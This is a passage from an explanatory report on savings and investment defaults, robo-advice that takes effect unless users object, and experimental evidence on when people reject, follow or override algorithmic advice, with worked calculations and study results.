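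Higher acceptance would not have raised the gain from escalation by much. When Choi and colleagues repeated the calculation with Vanguard's acceptance rates, the gain rose to only 0.9%, even on the generous assumption that none of the added increases would have happened anyway. In fact, contributions rose almost as fast among employees without escalation, so most of those who accepted it would probably have raised their rates at a similar pace without it.

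### Saving less in the next job

If automatic enrolment taught people to save, they should go on saving when they move to an employer that doesn't use it. Choukhmane tested this using the United Kingdom's introduction of automatic enrolment, which the largest employers had to start in 2012 and smaller ones in stages until 2017. During this period, a small firm that still required staff to opt in could hire one person from an employer with automatic enrolment and another from an employer without it.

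The workers whose previous employer had to enrol staff automatically saved less in their new employer's plan. In the published analysis, their participation was 12.8 percentage points lower and they contributed 0.55% of pay less. A superseded draft, Choukhmane (2019), reported a fall in contributions of 0.35% of pay. If the new employer also enrolled staff automatically, earlier automatic enrolment made no detectable difference.

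This is evidence against a lasting saving habit. People who have already built up some savings may feel less need to add to them. Workers who had been through automatic enrolment may also have known that their new employer would soon have to introduce it, and waited. Among workers whose new employer was not due to start within a year, Choukhmane found that participation was 7.5 points lower and contributions 0.12% of pay lower for those who had been through automatic enrolment. Neither difference was statistically significant. Waiting may therefore explain some of the original effect, but there is still no sign that years of accepting a default made people want to save more.

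### A default of 12%

Most studies of automatic enrolment involve defaults of 1% to 6% of pay, which few people would find alarming. Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a British firm that used a default of 12%. This was probably wrong for most of its staff, because the firm added nothing to the first 12% of pay that an employee contributed, then matched the next 6% pound for pound.

Someone who stayed at 12% for two years received nothing from the employer. If she had contributed 6% in the first year and 18% in the second, she would have paid in the same total and collected an extra 6% of a year's pay. An employee who couldn't afford 18% had little reason to tie up 12%. The 12% rate may have suited a few people, since anyone who went above it had to stay there until the next annual enrolment period.

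Among employees hired between July 2006 and June 2007, only 25% were still at the default contribution rate after 12 months. In earlier studies of plans with a 3% default, between 33% and 71% were still at the default after roughly comparable periods. Yet 66% of the British staff kept the default fund for the whole year, and nearly three-quarters of those who kept it had rejected the default rate. People who rejected the rate but kept the fund may have had a fair idea of how much they could afford to save but not of how to invest it, or the default fund may have suited them better than the default rate did.

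Choukhmane and de Silva (2026), in *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?*, compared American retirement plans with different default funds to work out what people would choose if changing funds took no effort. They estimated that 94% of investors would hold some shares, far more than one would infer from their actual accounts.

The employees who stayed at 12% earned about a third less than predicted from the salaries of colleagues at other rates. The default seems to have suited low earners less than high earners, because the low earners who opted out chose rates further from 12%. This makes it less likely that low earners stayed because 12% was close to what they wanted. Beshears, Guo and colleagues conclude that low earners found it harder to make an active decision, perhaps because they put it off or lacked financial expertise. So the default most influenced people for whom it was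 probably a costly mistake. The study covers one firm and has no comparison group without the default, so it can't show how many employees would have chosen 12% on their own.

A quarter of staff staying at 12% seems to conflict with the website experiment by Beshears, Mason and Benartzi, in which distant defaults had almost no influence. The difference may be that people in the experiment had the rate in front of them, whereas the British employees could stay at 12% without ever looking at it. Beshears, Guo and colleagues describe freelance psychologists in Italy who also had to visit a website, in their case to set their pension contributions at 10% of income or more. They chose 10.2% on average when the form had 10% filled in, and 11.7% when it had 20% filled in.

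### When a savings default has no effect

A savings default can also have no effect. In *When a Nudge Isn't Enough*, Bronchetti, Dee, Huffman and Magenheim (2013) ran an experiment with low-income Americans filing their tax returns. One group could ask to receive part of their refund as US savings bonds. For the other group, part of the refund went into bonds unless they chose otherwise. The default made no difference to how much people saved, and the results were precise enough to rule out an effect even a fifth as large as the one defaults have on participation in 401(k) plans.

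Many of these people already had plans for the money. A tax refund arrives as a lump sum when the recipient is thinking about it and may have a bill waiting, whereas a pension deduction takes a little from each pay packet, often before a new employee has got used to the full amount. But low income alone doesn't stop defaults from working, since low earners were the most likely to stay at 12%. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani found in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (2018) that automatic enrolment in a payroll savings account raised participation among employees in Afghanistan by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% match would have.

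### Advice without a default

Hung and Yoong (2010), in *Asking for Help*, tested investment advice without a default by having people divide hypothetical retirement savings between investments. Unsolicited advice had no effect on their choices. Participants who chose to get advice when it was optional ended up with better portfolios, even though they tended to have less financial ability to begin with. Because they had chosen to get advice, part of their improvement may reflect a willingness to act on it.

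People in judge-adviser studies typically move part of the way towards advice they didn't ask for, so the experiment doesn't show that people ignore all unrequested advice. But the experiment involved a portfolio, which is more complicated than a single estimate, and its participants had no money at stake. The comparison with pensions is still useful because a default, unlike advice, doesn't have to persuade anyone.

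### What is peculiar to pensions

Some of the pattern in retirement saving depends on how pensions work. An employee who doesn't join this month can join next month and make up the difference later, so she loses little by waiting. Choukhmane argues that this is why a modest switching cost of about $250 can account for so much inertia. People can also catch up later, eroding the gain from the default, only because the decision stays open for years. A single purchase offers no comparable chance, so the effect of a default there may not fade in the same way. Vesting rules and cash withdrawals on leaving a job are features of the American pension system in particular, and many other countries don't allow early withdrawals.

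Employer matches and tax relief also give people a reason to stay enrolled. *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, by Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter, examines what happened when Germany began to enrol low-income employees automatically in its public pension, a scheme in which the incentives were weaker for some workers. Participation rose by 23 percentage points, even though most employees opted out. The default had less effect where the incentives to stay were small, the options simple and opting out easy.

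A default can therefore have a large effect even when a large share of people override it. This should hold outside pensions too, because the effect depends on how many people the default moves. The German default also had more effect on employees who didn't know whether they were enrolled.

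## Recommendations that take effect unless the user objects

A pension plan usually has one default for everyone who joins, whereas a robo-adviser can work out a separate recommendation for each user. It can then either wait for the user to accept the recommendation or carry it out unless the user objects.

### Advice alone and advice by default

Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, compared both arrangements with no advice. They recruited 1,000 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and assigned them to three groups. Of these, 742 went on to the main experiment. Each had £50 of experimental money and could change their investments once a week for ten weeks. At the end, 100 randomly chosen participants received the value of their portfolios in real money.

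One group of 256 invested without advice. Another 242 saw a recommended portfolio every week but had to enter it themselves to use it. For the remaining 244, an algorithm put the recommended portfolio into effect each week unless they submitted a different one. Nearly 80% of each group signed up, so the promise of an algorithm did not attract more people.

Participants could choose from up to four assets. Each week had an equal chance of bringing one of three states, which determined the returns:

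| Asset | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10% | −10% | −10% | Weeks 1–10 |
| B | +180% | −90% | −90% | Weeks 1–10 |
| C | −90% | +180% | −90% | Weeks 4–10 |
| D | +20% | +20% | −64% | Weeks 7–10 |

Asset A resembles cash that loses value to inflation. B and C break even on average but vary widely, and holding equal amounts of both removes the difference between states 1 and 2. Nobody should buy D, although it looks attractive, because a mix of 40% A, 30% B and 30% C beats it in every state. That mix gains 23% in states 1 and 2 and loses 58% in state 3.

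To calibrate the advice, the researchers first had everyone choose one of five lotteries, ranging from a guaranteed 95p to an even chance of 5p or £2.08. They converted each choice into a degree of risk aversion and used a standard economic model to calculate which portfolio someone with that risk aversion would prefer. From week 4, the algorithm recommended that people who had chosen the guaranteed 95p keep 93% in asset A, and that people who had chosen the riskiest lottery keep nothing in A. Participants knew that the algorithm took their preferences into account, but not how.

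The researchers measured mistakes with the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a person would find exactly as good as a risky portfolio. For each week they calculated the certainty equivalent, per pound invested, of the portfolio she held and of the best one for her. They then multiplied the weekly values together:

loss = £50 × (product of the ten best values − product of the ten actual values)

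A person indifferent to risk cares only about the average return. Her best portfolio is worth 1.00 per pound each week, and asset A is worth 0.90. If she leaves everything in A for ten weeks, she loses £50 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or £32.57. The most cautious participants would lose only about 55p by doing the same, because their best portfolio is nearly all A.

| | No advice | Advice only | Advice by default |
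|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks in which the portfolio was adjusted for the better | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Balanced B against C correctly | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Share of money in D, weeks 7–10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Held only A in week 10 | 38.65% | 25.21% | 0.41% |
| Visited the platform in week 10 | 35.86% | 42.44% | 55.79% |
| Average loss | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

Advice that took effect by default was worth almost £7.50 on a £50 stake. About £4.60 of this came from seeing the advice and £2.80 from having the algorithm carry it out. Even without the default, the advice kept most of people's money out of D, though some participants still insisted on it. One emailed the researchers to say that D was clearly the best choice and that the algorithm would be overruled until its advice changed.

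The default helped most with rebalancing. Someone who starts the week with £20 in A and £30 in B and meets state 2 ends it with £18 and £3, so B falls from 60% of her money to 14%. Rebalancing takes a few minutes and makes little difference in any single week, and people who were shown advice often didn't bother.

Participants in the default group visited the platform more than the others did, mostly to check their portfolio or confirm the algorithm's choice. About 34% of this activity was to override that choice. In about 10% of weeks, they replaced the recommended portfolio with one that was worse by the researchers' measure.

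The £7.50 is a gain in certainty equivalents, so it isn't money that anyone received. The average portfolio across all three groups finished at £19.22, less than £2 above what £50 would have been worth after ten weeks in asset A.

### What the design builds in

The experiment's rules explain much of the fall from 38.65% to 0.41% in people holding only the cash-like asset, A. Both groups without default implementation began with all their money in A, so their week-10 figures include anyone who had never invested. The gap between the groups widened over the ten weeks, which suggests that others had moved back into A. In the default group, however, an override lasted only one week. A participant who moved everything into A and forgot to log in the following week was invested again, whereas someone in the advice-only group would have stayed in A. The 0.41% therefore includes only people who chose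 A in week 10, regardless of their earlier choices.

Holding only A isn't much of a mistake for a cautious person. She counted as an investor if the algorithm kept 93% of her money in A, but as having left the market if she kept 100% there herself. The losses in pounds are better evidence that the default helped, because they reflect the whole portfolio and how much each mistake mattered to the person who made it.

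Those losses, however, are calculated on the assumption that the algorithm was right. It had the true returns and probabilities, which a commercial robo-adviser has to estimate. Lambrecht and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment concerns an ideal robo-adviser, and that anyone who followed the advice made optimal decisions by construction. Any override that moves a participant away from the recommended portfolio therefore counts as a loss, even if she knows something about her own tastes that the lottery did not measure.

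A choice between lotteries worth about £2 is weak evidence of how someone wants to invest £50. The algorithm treated people who took the riskiest lottery as indifferent to risk and put all their money into B for the first three weeks. Those who let it do so had a 74% chance of having £1.40 or less by week 4, a risk to which some people who gambled with £2 would surely have objected. The model recommends this because the average outcome is still £50, thanks to a 1 in 27 chance of ending up with almost £1,100.

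Suppose the algorithm confuses two users and gives the most cautious one a portfolio meant for someone who likes risk, with 19% in A and the rest split between B and C. She has a one in three chance each week of losing three-quarters of her money. By the experiment's formula, a week in this portfolio is as bad for her as a certain loss of 58%. Staying entirely in A, the inertia that the default was meant to cure, is as bad as losing 10% a week, only slightly worse than the 9.6% for the right portfolio.

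A faulty recommendation would hurt everyone in the default group who didn't object, but only those in the advice-only group who acted on it. In week 10, 44% of the default group didn't visit the platform, so they would have kept the faulty portfolio. If visitors had overridden it at the usual rate of 34%, about 81% of the group would have kept it.

### Advice that waits for a click

The robo-adviser in many French employee savings plans leaves more to the user. Employees in these plans receive part of their pay to invest in a menu of funds, and usually can't withdraw it for five years or until retirement. Brière and Bianchi (2022), in *Augmenting Investment Decisions with Robo-Advice*, studied a service that a large asset manager introduced in 2017. An employee answers questions about her attitude to risk, financial knowledge and investment horizon, and the robo-adviser proposes a portfolio.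 If she accepts, it makes the changes. If her portfolio later drifts too far from the target, it emails her an alert, and a second one a month later if nothing has changed. It doesn't adjust the portfolio unless she logs in and approves.

By November 2018, 646,884 employees had access to the service. Of these, 189,918 began signing up, but only 14,576 subscribed, or 2.3% of those with access. In a comparison group whose portfolios had drifted equally far without an alert, 11.4% adjusted them. Subscribers who received an alert were 19 percentage points more likely to do so. The alerts prompted some people to act, but most alerts evidently led to no adjustment.

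Since employees chose whether to subscribe, subscribers might have started to manage their money better anyway. Brière and Bianchi dealt with this in several ways:

- They compared changes in each subscriber's behaviour with changes among employees whose firms didn't offer the service. They then repeated this with employees who had declined it, and with "robo-curious" employees who had begun to sign up but stopped. The results were similar.
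- They compared everyone at firms with the service, subscribers or not, with everyone at firms without it. An individual employee has little say over whether her firm offers it. The effects pointed the same way but were much smaller, as one would expect when so few people subscribe.
- They used the share of colleagues who had subscribed to predict whether an employee would.
- They compared subscribers whose risk scores fell just above and just below a cutoff at which the robo-adviser recommends more shares. Those just above it held about 5 percentage points more in shares.

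The comparison around the cutoff is the most convincing, because people with nearly identical answers got different advice. It shows that the recommendation affected what subscribers held, but not that subscribing made them better off. Predicting subscription from colleagues' behaviour is less reliable, since firms with many subscribers also had older employees with more savings.

In the 2022 estimates, subscribing was associated with increases of 8.7 percentage points in the share of money in equities and 5.4 points in annual returns. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) followed accounts for longer, until June 2021, and found increases of 3 and 2 points. The longer period is probably the main reason the estimates fell. The 2024 paper also used the robo-curious as its main comparison group, but that choice had made little difference in the 2022 estimates.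 Brière works for Amundi, the company that provides the service.

Bianchi and Brière then estimated what subscribers would have earned if the robo-adviser had adjusted their portfolios automatically at every alert. The average difference was 0.05% a year, or €17 on savings of €34,000. In their 2026 article in *Management Science*, they likewise conclude that letting investors keep control costs them little on average.

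Default implementation saved people much more in the British experiment, £2.80 on £50 in ten weeks, but asset B could lose 90% of its value in a week. A mixture of ordinary funds drifts slowly, so missing an adjustment does less damage. The French subscribers had also already agreed to a portfolio and had it put in place, so the 0.05% covers only what was lost by leaving later adjustments to them. It doesn't include anything lost by the 98% who never subscribed.

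Younger employees, women and people with small portfolios were less likely than average to adjust after an alert, and subscribers in general responded less when markets were falling. Bianchi and Brière list the effects in bad times as an open question.

### The price of a right to override

A right to override may persuade people to use an algorithm they would otherwise refuse, but it also lets them spoil good advice. The average benefit across everyone who is offered the algorithm is roughly

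uptake × (gain from the algorithm − loss from overrides)

so the right is worth granting if it raises uptake by enough to cover the damage.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) argue in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly. In the paper's three studies, participants earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result.

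It did not in a stock-trading experiment by Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), reported in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*. The 409 participants, mostly students in Pisa, traded three fictional stocks three times a day. They traded alone for one week and with an algorithm for another, in either order, then chose whether to use the algorithm in a third week. Each stock was in either a good state, with a 70% chance of rising, or a bad state, with a 30% chance, and usually stayed in the same state from one round to the next.

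An active algorithm held a stock whenever the good state was more likely, while a passive one made no trades. Some participants could override the algorithm and others couldn't. Gaudeul and Giannetti scored trading from −1 (every decision was the opposite of the best one) to 1 (every decision was the best available). People trading alone in the first week scored 0.02.

| | Score with the algorithm in week 1 | Later chose it, if they had used it in week 1 | Later chose it, if they had used it in week 2 |
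|---|---|---|---|
| Active, no override | 0.55 | 37.8% | 41.2% |
| Active, override allowed | 0.32 | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| Passive, no override | 0.13 | 37.5% | 19.0% |
| Passive, override allowed | 0.17 | 43.1% | 31.6% |

The right to override raised uptake noticeably only among people who had just spent a week with the algorithm. For the active algorithm, it also removed about 44% of the improvement over trading alone. Even with the uptake figures more favourable to overrides, multiplying uptake by improvement gives a larger average gain without overrides (0.412 × 0.53 = 0.22) than with them (0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15). Uptake of the version with overrides would have had to reach about 73% to make up for the worse trading. This calculation assumes that people who choose an algorithm gain as much from it as the average participant, which may not be true. With the passive algorithm, the right to override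 raised uptake and did not detectably worsen trading.

So overriding advice is likely to do more harm when the advice is better. Yet participants overrode the active algorithm more often (21.9% of its decisions) than the passive one (12.0%), although an ideal trader would never have overridden the active algorithm and would often have overridden the passive one.

The two sets of experiments need not conflict. A person who can only adjust a forecast slightly can do less harm than one who can reverse a trade, and in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* the increase in uptake was large. A limited right to adjust may therefore be a better compromise than an unlimited one, at least if the algorithm is known to be good. If the algorithm might be badly wrong, the limit also restricts how much users can protect themselves from its errors.

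### The argument from easy override

It is tempting to think that a default recommendation can't do much harm because nobody has to keep it. The argument depends on three premises:

1. Overriding the recommendation costs the user very little.
2. She notices if it doesn't suit her.
3. If it is harming her, she acts.

If all three hold, people keep only the recommendations that suit them, or that are too slightly wrong to be worth changing.

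Overriding a recommendation is often mechanically easy. In the British experiment, it took one visit to a website. But because the algorithm reinstated its own portfolio every week, a participant who disagreed with it had to object up to ten times and needed a better portfolio to replace it with. People who invested without advice lost £10 on average, so for many of them the hard part of an override would have been working out what to hold instead. A user may know that her portfolio is too risky without knowing which funds to sell.

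Noticing a bad fit is harder still, because advice often turns out well or badly by chance. The active algorithm in the trading experiment used the best possible strategy but was right only 54.8% of the time. A user would need to see roughly 670 independent recommendations to have an 80% chance of telling it apart from a coin toss by the usual statistical standard, but a week of trading offered at most 63.

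People still drew conclusions from the results they saw. Gaudeul and Giannetti found that 46% of the traders with the worst results on their own later chose the algorithm, compared with 31% of those with the best, even though results depended heavily on luck. In Lambrecht and colleagues' study, participants in the British default group departed further from the recommended portfolio after weeks in which every risky asset had lost money. Such weeks were just as likely whether the advice was good or bad, so these overrides were a response to disappointment and couldn't reliably correct mistakes. The analysis was exploratory, but the pattern is what one would expect from people who can see their losses but not how the algorithm works.

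The remaining premise, that people who are being harmed will act, is doubtful. At the British firm with the 12% pension default, low earners were the most likely to keep it, though it probably served them badly. In the French plans, the people least likely to respond to an alert included those with the smallest portfolios. People usually did not respond even to a correct warning emailed with a remedy attached.

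The evidence in favour of default implementation also counts against this premise. Participants in the advice-only group were shown a better portfolio and were free to adopt it, yet they lost more than twice as much as the default group. Default implementation helped because people often fail to act when acting would benefit them. If they often keep a poor portfolio even when shown a better one, there is little reason to expect them to replace a bad default when they have to find the better option themselves. A company therefore can't justify its default on the grounds that customers are passive and also claim that a bad default would be harmless because they would notice and reject it.

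Defenders of defaults can fairly reply that without default implementation, the money stays where it was, which is also a default, and one that nobody chose for its merits. Lambrecht and colleagues argue that carrying out advice by default counters the inertia that keeps people in cash, and cite a British survey in which more than 40% of adults with at least £10,000 to invest held all of it in cash savings. Requiring active consent can also mean that people who would benefit don't sign up. If the French service suits even a tenth of the employees with access to it, most of the people it could help have never signed up.

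Defenders can add that an imperfect right to override is better than none. Some users know that they will need their money next month, or that the algorithm has misunderstood them, and a mandate would stop them from opting out. In the earlier model of opting out, being able to override limits the loss for anyone who notices the problem, however bad the default is.

This reply justifies having a default and letting people leave it, but it doesn't show that the default is harmless. It compares one default with another, so it supports the recommendation only if the recommendation is better than what would otherwise happen. The company has to establish this before the recommendation takes effect, because the number of customers who later object is a poor test. Many participants in the British experiment would have kept the portfolio even if it had been wrong for all of them.

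The case for automatic implementation also depends on the decision. Restoring a portfolio to an allocation the user has already approved carries little risk, though the French estimates suggest that little is lost by asking her first. Moving a cautious saver out of cash for the first time can do much more good, but also much more harm if the algorithm has misjudged her. A company could ask for active agreement to a large first move and make later adjustments automatically. It could also make an override last until the user cancels it, so that she doesn't have to reject the same recommendation every week.

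## When people reject machine advice and when they follow it too readily

In the stock-trading experiment by Gaudeul and Giannetti, people overrode a good algorithm more often than one that did nothing, which may reflect algorithm aversion. In other settings, automation bias leads people to follow a system they should have checked. A third tendency, algorithm appreciation, is to give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person.

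One person can show all three, because each term involves a different comparison. A doctor shows appreciation if she trusts a program's estimate of a tumour's size more than a colleague's identical estimate. She shows automation bias if she accepts the program's reading of an X-ray without looking at the image. She shows aversion if she sees a model wrongly predict which patients would return to hospital and then goes back to her own, less accurate predictions.

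### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In three of the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to play a university admissions officer and use details from past business students' applications to forecast how those students had performed relative to their classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same kind of data. In the first study, the researchers randomly divided 361 participants into four groups. One saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the true results, another made 15 forecasts and got feedback, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

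The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The result was the same in two studies where people ranked American states by number of airline passengers and made errors 90–97% larger than the model's. Across all five studies, 83% of participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet the participants who saw both were among the least likely to choose it.

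In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. After seeing the model perform, people were about equally confident in the model and the human, and most of those who rated the two equally chose the human.

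Losing some confidence in a model that turns out to be less accurate than expected is reasonable, but choosing a forecaster with larger errors instead is a mistake. People also made this mistake when choosing between the model and another participant, so pride in their own judgement can't fully explain it.

### Appreciation before any feedback

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested how people respond to an algorithm before seeing it make any mistakes. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Some read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. On average, people revised their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when it was attributed to the algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to other people.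 Participants also moved further toward the algorithm's advice when they predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and how attractive one stranger would find another (38% against 26%). When 119 researchers predicted the results of the attraction experiment, they expected on average that participants would give the algorithm's advice less weight than advice from people.

These results are consistent with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants preferred the model or were indifferent when they had seen no results. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without feedback, 88% of participants chose the model over another participant's estimate, and 66% chose it over their own. Experiments that ask people to choose between an algorithm and themselves may therefore partly measure how attached people are to their own opinions.

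People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that combined 314 people's estimates. To be most accurate, they should have given the person's advice a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of 1. They gave the person's advice 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they underweighted the algorithm's advice by more.

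Logg and colleagues also compared 301 online participants with 70 American national security professionals, many of whom made forecasts for their jobs. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' forecasts. That comparison involved only three forecasts, one of which came with poor advice, so it is weak evidence about experts in general.

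### Which conditions explain the difference

A meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 people. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and don't think the task calls for personal treatment. In studies that met both conditions, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations. In the others, they preferred humans by 0.50. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales and estimating a painting's age.

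Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much the task called for personal treatment, so the ratings only approximate what participants believed. But the theory fits the earlier experiments well. Seeing the model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in it until it no longer seemed better than a human, and most then chose the human.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effects from two decades of consumer research and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years, so older laboratory results may exaggerate how much people resist AI today. The two meta-analyses have conflicting findings on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, whereas *AI aversion or appreciation?*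 found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms.

Responses also depend on whether people have to act on the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis in which people generally preferred human advice when deciding whether to follow it, but had no significant preference when they only evaluated the content. Surveys in which people rate AI advice may therefore overestimate how many would follow it. These averages don't measure whether people preferred the better advice.

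### Human advisers who reduce resistance

*Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments, found that attempts to reduce algorithm aversion worked on average, with an overall effect of 0.23. One possible approach is having a person explain the algorithm. *Algorithm Aversion: Theory and Evidence from Robo-Advice* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023) studied a service from Vanguard, where Greig works. An algorithm manages each client's portfolio, while a human adviser explains the plan and stays in touch. Vanguard assigns advisers largely by workload, so the assignment is close to random.

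The researchers classified advisers by how many of their other clients stayed with the service. Clients of high-retention advisers were less likely to quit than clients of low-retention advisers in both calm and turbulent markets. In calm markets, they were about 23% less likely to quit.

Greig and colleagues consider three reasons for quitting: a client may dislike dealing with an algorithm, expect it to perform badly, or be unsure how well it will perform. Uncertainty matters because a client who is unsure learns more from each result. In their model, the weight she gives to the latest return is

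precision of one return / (precision of her initial belief + precision of one return)

If the two are equally precise, the weight is 0.5, so a return 20 points below her expectation lowers it by 10 points. If an adviser makes her initial belief nine times as precise, the weight is 0.1 and her expectation falls by 2 points.

High-retention advisers reduced quitting by about 21% even among experienced clients, who should already know roughly how well the algorithm performs. Correcting these clients' expectations should make little difference, so Greig and colleagues take this as a sign that dislike of dealing with an algorithm matters more than pessimism about its performance.

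Every client had a human adviser, so the study compares advisers who are better and worse at keeping clients, and can't show what happens when clients have no adviser. Advisers might also keep clients through salesmanship, which the study's model allows for. Staying in the service benefits clients only if they are better off than they would be if they left.

### Following a system without checking it

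*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) that explained automation bias as a problem of limited attention. People who use automated systems in aviation, medicine and the armed forces are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to attend to. They may act on a false warning, or miss a real problem because no warning appeared.

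Skipping a check sometimes makes sense. Suppose that checking takes one minute, catches every error and saves half an hour of rework per error. If the system errs once in 100 cases, checking all of them takes 100 minutes and saves only 30, so the checks aren't worth doing. If each error instead takes ten hours to fix, the same checks save 600 minutes and are worth doing. A user who learns to skip checks on routine cases may keep skipping them when the stakes are higher.

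Campagner and colleagues (2026) analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions. Clinicians' decisions matched the AI's up to 81% of the time, but the AI's influence on them and how appropriately they relied on it both varied. The researchers found evidence of both automation bias and clinicians anchoring on their own first judgements.

### Overrides in professional work

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, interactions between drugs and unsuitable doses, and doctors often dismiss the warnings. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, studied 157,483 alerts and found that doctors had overridden 52.6% of them. Reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate. Doctors overrode two types of alert about equally often, but with very different justification:

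| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |

A doctor may have good reason to override an allergy alert, for instance if the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction. But overriding a correct warning about kidney function can leave a patient on a harmful dose. In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) judged about 82% of overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

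Some bad overrides happen because people see so many alerts that they stop paying attention to them, which is called alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a clinical reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. If fatigue is the cause, removing useless alerts should help more than telling clinicians to be careful.

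Many judges who see risk scores override them badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American bail decisions. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they developed a way to estimate it from differences between judges. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most were no better than chance. The other 10%, who did better than the algorithm, seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked and to react less to striking recent events.

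*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Besides the score, they could draw on the caller's account and the family's records.

### When an override should help

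An override improves on the system only if the person is right more often than the system in the cases she overrides. Her accuracy on other cases doesn't matter, nor does the system's overall accuracy. If she overrides a share *s* of all decisions,

final accuracy = system's accuracy + *s* × (accuracy of her overrides − system's accuracy in the same cases)

Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases and a caseworker overrides it in 20:

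| Task | Overrides that are right | System's accuracy in those 20 cases | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | 60% | 40% | 84 |
| Yes-or-no | 40% | 60% | 76 |
| Several options | 40% | 20% | 84 |

In a yes-or-no task, overrides help only if the system is wrong in more than half of the cases a person chooses to override. With several options, overrides that are right 40% of the time can still help, as long as the system would have been right less often in those cases.

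Someone who is better than chance at spotting a system's errors can still make its decisions less accurate by overriding it. The caseworker in the second row overrides 8 of the system's 20 errors (40%) and 12 of its 80 correct recommendations (15%). She is more than twice as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, but she lowers the number of correct decisions from 80 to 76. Because the system is usually right, the correct recommendations she overrides can outnumber the errors she catches, even if she overrides only a small share of them.

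This problem gets worse as the system improves. The caseworker in the first row overrides 60% of errors and 10% of correct recommendations. If she did the same with a system that was right 95% of the time, then in every 100 cases she would correct 3 errors and spoil 9.5 right answers on average, leaving 88.5 correct decisions. She would have to override more selectively to be useful again.

The best grounds for an override are therefore facts that the system doesn't have and that clearly change the answer. A shop manager may know that a festival will double sales next weekend. She also has to recognise when she has no such knowledge. In *Human-algorithm collaboration with private information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) found that people tend to give an algorithm's advice much the same weight whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional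 Search?* (2026) also notes this tendency.

Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 100 every weekend, and the manager always settles halfway between its forecast and her own. On an ordinary weekend she guesses 140, settles on 120 and sells 100. On the festival weekend she correctly expects 200 but settles on 150. She gives the algorithm too little weight on the first weekend and too much on the second.

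### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

Comparing people who have AI advice with people who don't shows whether the advice helps them, but not whether they add anything to the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 effects from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

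The result depended on who was stronger to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by an average of 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one experiment with the same design for different tasks, accuracy was:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
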